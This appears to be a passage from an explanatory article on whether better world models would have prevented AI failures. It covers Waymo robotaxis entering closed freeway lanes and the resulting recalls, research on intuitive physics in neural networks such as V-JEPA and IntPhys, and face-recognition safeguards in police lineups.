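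A witness may not provide an independent check on a face-recognition match. If software picks the face most like the culprit's from millions, and police put that face in a lineup, a witness may well choose it because of the same resemblance. Under a 2024 court settlement in Robert Williams's case, Detroit police may not base a lineup only on a face-recognition lead, or seek an arrest warrant based only on the lead and a resulting lineup. Detectives must document independent evidence and get a supervisor's approval, according to Eurasia Review.

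There seems to be no published study of whether such rules reduce wrongful arrests. Written warnings alone have failed in some places. North Dakota and West Fargo had policies against relying only on face recognition, according to Lipps's complaint, but the detective who sought her arrest worked for a different city. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's database says that its results are never "matches" and that officers must investigate independently, but Jacksonville's police are accused of repeatedly skipping that step. Detroit's rule has a better chance of working because it applies when a detective asks for a warrant, and a supervisor has to see the other evidence.

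Police also need the right kind of evidence. Checking where Lipps was on the day of the thefts could have exposed a false match. With the stolen Facebook photographs, comparing more faces would only have strengthened the case against the wrong man. Police needed to find out who controlled the dating account, for example from its login records or the phone that used it.

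## Would a better model of the world have prevented these failures?

Several prominent researchers think that today's systems rely on shortcuts because they lack a working model of the world. They argue that without one, these systems can label what is in front of them but fail when a scene differs too much from their training data.

The claim that a better world model would have prevented these failures is hard to test if "world model" covers everything a competent driver knows. Splitting the idea into parts makes it easier to test, because a system can have one part and lack another.

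| Part of a world model | What a test would ask | A case on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that persist when unseen | If a ball rolls behind a screen, does the system still expect it to be there? | The police officer whom traffic hid from a Waymo |
| Physical dynamics | Can the system predict where a falling or struck object will go? | The woman a Nissan threw in front of a Cruise car |
| Other people's intentions | Can it predict what somebody is trying to do? | Elaine Herzberg crossing the road in Tempe |
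| What a scene means | Can it infer a rule or a danger from how objects are arranged? | A row of cones that closes a freeway lane |

### The case that something is missing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, describes one such failure in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). A Tesla driving itself encountered a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The system recognised neither the person, who was partly behind the sign, nor the sign, which was not in its usual place by the road, and the driver had to take over. Marcus's 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* describes a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of the things in some part of the world. Chatbots can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves, which he takes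 as evidence that they have no such representation of the board.

In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2018), Melanie Mitchell wrote that AI systems lacked the essence of human intelligence, "understanding the situations we experience". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that common sense is a collection of world models that an agent uses to judge "what is likely, what is plausible, and what is impossible". He points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice because years of watching the world have already taught them how objects and people behave.

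Their common argument is strongest for rare events. More unusual combinations of circumstances arise on roads than any company can collect examples of. A person can often work out what a combination implies without having seen it before, but a system that lacks this ability needs a new fix for each one.

The three disagree about the solution. Marcus wants engineers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, in what *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) calls a "hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based approach". LeCun wants a network to learn its world model by watching video and predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, without details such as the movement of every leaf beside the road. Mitchell, who is less committed to a design, called for less focus on ever larger networks and datasets and more study of intelligence itself.

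### The cars already had models of their surroundings

Uber's and Cruise's cars both kept lists of nearby objects, with their positions, speeds and predicted paths. These were crude but explicit world models, and investigators could identify their defects. Uber's software discarded an object's past positions when its label changed, and Cruise's never checked whether two other road users might collide.

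Marcus could fairly reply that a representation that resets itself is neither persistent nor stable. But Uber's case is a problem for his proposal as well as for his opponents, because engineers had written down a wrong assumption about where pedestrians cross. An explicit model is easier to inspect and repair than a learned one, but it leaves out whatever its designers did not think of.

Nor does object permanence require anything like human understanding. A tracker can keep a hidden object on its list by calculating

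expected position = last position + speed × time hidden

and allowing a wider margin of error the longer the object stays out of view. A pedestrian who walks behind a five-metre van at 1.4 metres per second should reappear after about 3.6 seconds. The rule fails if she stops or turns back, but it is enough to tell the car that somebody is probably there.

Ordinary engineering has also fixed some failures. Waymo's software sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar thin barriers, and its cars hit them in at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. By the end of 2024, the company had updated all 1,212 cars to detect these barriers, without having to teach the software what a gate is for.

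Waymo's later recalls are less simple, because detecting the object was often not the problem.

| Waymo recall | Did the software detect the hazard? | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | Sometimes not | Hit them at low speed | Software update |
| School buses | Yes | Stopped, then set off too early | Software update, which NHTSA is now examining |
| Flooded road | Yes, as a possible flood | Slowed but did not stop | Limits on where the cars could drive |
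| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | Unclear | Drove in at speed | Software update and changes to operations |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Unclear | Drove in | No freeway driving for now |

The flood case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) comes closest to what Mitchell has in mind. An empty Waymo encountered impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, and its software interpreted the scene partly correctly but did not reach the obvious conclusion.

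A car without human common sense is not necessarily more dangerous than a human driver. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Human drivers have excellent world models, but they also drink, text and fall asleep. The same article cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis struggled with situations people handle instinctively. These findings are compatible, since a car can misjudge rare situations and still crash less often.

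### Could larger networks learn what is missing?

A network may also build a model of the world that nobody designed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match, so the network was using the representation.

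*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to be cautious about such results. The researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that do not exist. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, one network's share of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two thirds. A network trained on random routes handled detours better than one trained on efficient routes, probably because it had seen more of the city's out-of-the-way streets.

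More data may help if it is more varied. A robotaxi company's recordings are mostly of ordinary journeys, and adding more of those may do little.

### Eleven entries into closed lanes

Waymo's trouble on freeways is a good test of the idea that these failures come from a poor model of the world. The industry long expected freeways to be the easy part, with "no jaywalkers, no unprotected left turns", in the words of Andrew Hawkins of The Verge, quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025.

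NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed by Waymo, lists thirteen times the company's cars entered construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. That month, Waymo passenger Elliot Slade saw construction signs, flashing lights and police ahead and felt the car speed up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

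Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents, Rivers reports. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) says that on 6 November the company made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* describes this as an adjustment to where the cars could drive, so it may not have changed how they interpreted a scene. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

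California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides nationwide the following week. Waymo told reporters that none of the closed-lane events had caused a collision or injury. Hawkins said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that Waymo had already released software to address the problem, but The Straits Times reports that the company had finished the update for police hand signals and was still working on the one for closed lanes.

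Counting these incidents separately makes them look more independent than they are. All thirteen in the first group happened on three days. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so once one car misreads a set of cones, the next is likely to misread them too.

### Did the cars miss the cones or misread them?

According to the June filing, the cars entered freeway construction zones because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because it failed to recognise the zones, or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* mentions only the failure to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, which makes the fault sound more like a perception failure than the filing does.

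The phrase "failing to recognise the construction zone" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the software did not detect the cones, or that it detected each one but did not treat the row as a barrier.

A rough calculation supports the second reading. American guidelines place the cones beside a closed lane no more than about 130 feet apart where the speed limit is 65 mph. A car 6.5 feet wide that drifts sideways at 3 feet per second takes about two seconds to cross the line of cones, and at 65 mph it travels about 200 feet in that time. A car that had not detected the cones would therefore hit at least one. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn events, which suggests the cars steered through the gaps. The argument is weaker if the cars were moving slowly, if a cone was missing, or if Waymo doesn't count a toppled cone as a collision.

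If the cars did steer through the gaps, the software had an accurate model of where the cones were, but its model did not include the fact that a 130-foot gap between two cones is closed to traffic. Phil Koopman takes a similar view. In Clubic's summary of his interview with The Verge, he attributes the trouble to end-to-end learning, which can fail when something familiar, such as a gap between cones, appears in an unusual context. This explanation is plausible, but the filings do not confirm it, and Waymo's system still keeps an explicit list of objects.

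The other cause in the June filing doesn't require the software to misunderstand the road. Suppose a lorry brakes suddenly in the open lane, and the lane beside it is empty because it is closed. Software that gives too much weight to avoiding the lorry will move into the closed lane, even if it has recognised the closure. Engineers can fix that by changing the weights. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its driving more aggressive, which could have had a similar effect.

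Waymo's June update was meant to correct the priorities, but the cars kept entering closed lanes. The November filing, as quoted by Wilkins, refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Together, these make poor recognition the more likely explanation for the autumn events, though one phrase in a recall notice is weak evidence. Waymo could settle this by disclosing whether the cars' object lists included the cones and which lanes the software had marked as closed.

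### The rolling roadblock

On 6 November a Waymo tried to overtake California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Officers do this by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that crews ahead can clear debris or deal with an accident. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

The Waymo robotaxi aimed for a space that was really there, so better physics would not have helped. The software failed to infer what the officers intended with their rolling roadblock. Mack Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* presents this as a weakness in handling novel situations. Hogan admits that the first rolling roadblock he met as a driver confused him too, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

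Hogan did not need to understand the manoeuvre to respond safely, only to notice that something was odd and be cautious. Waymo's cars can often do this in a city, where a car that cannot interpret a scene can stop and contact a remote operator for help. On a freeway, a car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet in five seconds, and stopping in a live lane is dangerous. Hawkins says speed and the delay in getting remote help are major reasons freeways are harder. The cars may therefore have the same gap in understanding on city streets, where it does less damage.

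### What can a network learn about physics from video?

Psychologists test infants' knowledge of objects by showing them something impossible and measuring how long they stare. Researchers have adapted the method for neural networks by showing them two nearly identical videos, for example of a ball that rolls behind a screen. When the screen drops, the ball is there in one video and gone in the other. A network that has learned that objects persist should make a larger prediction error on the video where the ball is gone.

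Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network built on LeCun's approach. It turns each moment of a video into a list of numbers, z, and predicts the next list, ẑ, from what came before. The researchers measured surprise as

surprise = average over the video of |ẑ − z|

and counted how often the impossible video produced the larger value. Guessing would score 50 per cent. V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, a test that includes object permanence, while networks that predict pixels and chatbots that accept video were close to guessing. Nobody had programmed in the idea of an object.

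This is good evidence that a network can learn object permanence by prediction alone, as LeCun claims. Marcus's side has evidence too. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO, a network that represents a scene as separate objects. It learned several physical concepts from as little as 28 hours of video, and did much worse without the object representation. But the researchers gave PLATO the outlines of the objects, and finding those outlines is much of the work on a real street.

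V-JEPA's near-perfect score fell to 66 and 62 per cent on two similar collections. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) then tested the same kind of knowledge in more complicated computer-generated scenes. Most models scored at or near 50 per cent, while people were almost always right.

Another 2025 benchmark, by Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, tests directly for shortcuts. Each question comes with two videos that look almost the same but have opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it is right about both. People scored 92.9 per cent, and the best open model scored 40.2, where guessing would score 25. These results are more than a year old, and scores on the altered-picture test with the three-legged birds rose steeply in about that time, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do in December 2026.

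Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video. Its researchers then trained a version on under 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. To pick something up, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and carries out the one whose result best matches a picture of the goal. It successfully moved unfamiliar objects in new settings about 65 to 80 per cent of the time.

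That result is impressive for so little robot data, but it falls far short of what driving requires. A robot arm can fail one time in four without hurting anybody, and nobody can give a car a picture of the correct outcome when a police officer raises a hand. The physics tests also leave out most of what the things in a scene mean, so a model could get every vanishing ball right and still drive between the cones.

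### Generated roads and real ones

Car companies also use "world model" to mean a system that generates video of what might happen next on the road. Wayve, a British self-driving company, introduced one called GAIA-1 in 2023. It has more than nine billion parameters, was trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London, and can be prompted with video, a text description or a steering command. A later version, GAIA-3, is mainly for testing and can replay a recorded drive while changing the path the car takes.

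Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street. Two months later, a real Waymo car drove into floodwater, which led to the recall. Waymo has not published which scenes it used for training or how the software performed in them, so the incident doesn't prove that the simulator is useless. But the ability to simulate a flood does not guarantee that a company's cars will respond correctly to a real one.

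GAIA and Waymo's simulator produce training and test scenes for the software that steers the car. A simulator could generate thousands of roadworks scenes with closed lanes, varying the cone spacing, the lighting and which signs are missing. Somebody would still have to specify that those lanes are closed, and the simulator might place the cones in ways no road crew would. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) found that the realism of a generated video was unrelated to how well it obeyed physics, so engineers can't judge a simulator's physics by how realistic its videos look.

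Some companies are also trying to make driving software better at interpreting scenes. In a 2025 account of its technology, Waymo described a vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, for rare and complicated situations. In its example, the sensors might detect enough room to pass a burning vehicle, while the vision-language model signals that the car should take another route. Closed lanes require almost exactly the same distinction between a path that is clear and one the car should take. Waymo hasn't said whether this model was running in the cars that drove between the cones or, if it was, what it produced.

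Research on driving networks offers some indirect support for learned world models. In *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (2024), Li, Fan and colleagues trained a driving network to plan the car's path and also to predict its own internal summary of the next camera frame. The added prediction task improved its driving scores on recorded journeys and in a simulator. Recorded journeys are an easy test, though, because the other road users in them cannot react to what the network does.

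Neither Waymo nor Wayve appears to have published evidence that a learned world model reduces perception failures on public roads. Waymo's low crash rates don't show this, because they reflect the whole system, including its lidar, maps, remote staff and choice of roads. A company could get much better evidence by running two versions of its software on the same recorded drives, one with the learned model and one without, and counting how often each lost track of a pedestrian or treated a closed lane as open.
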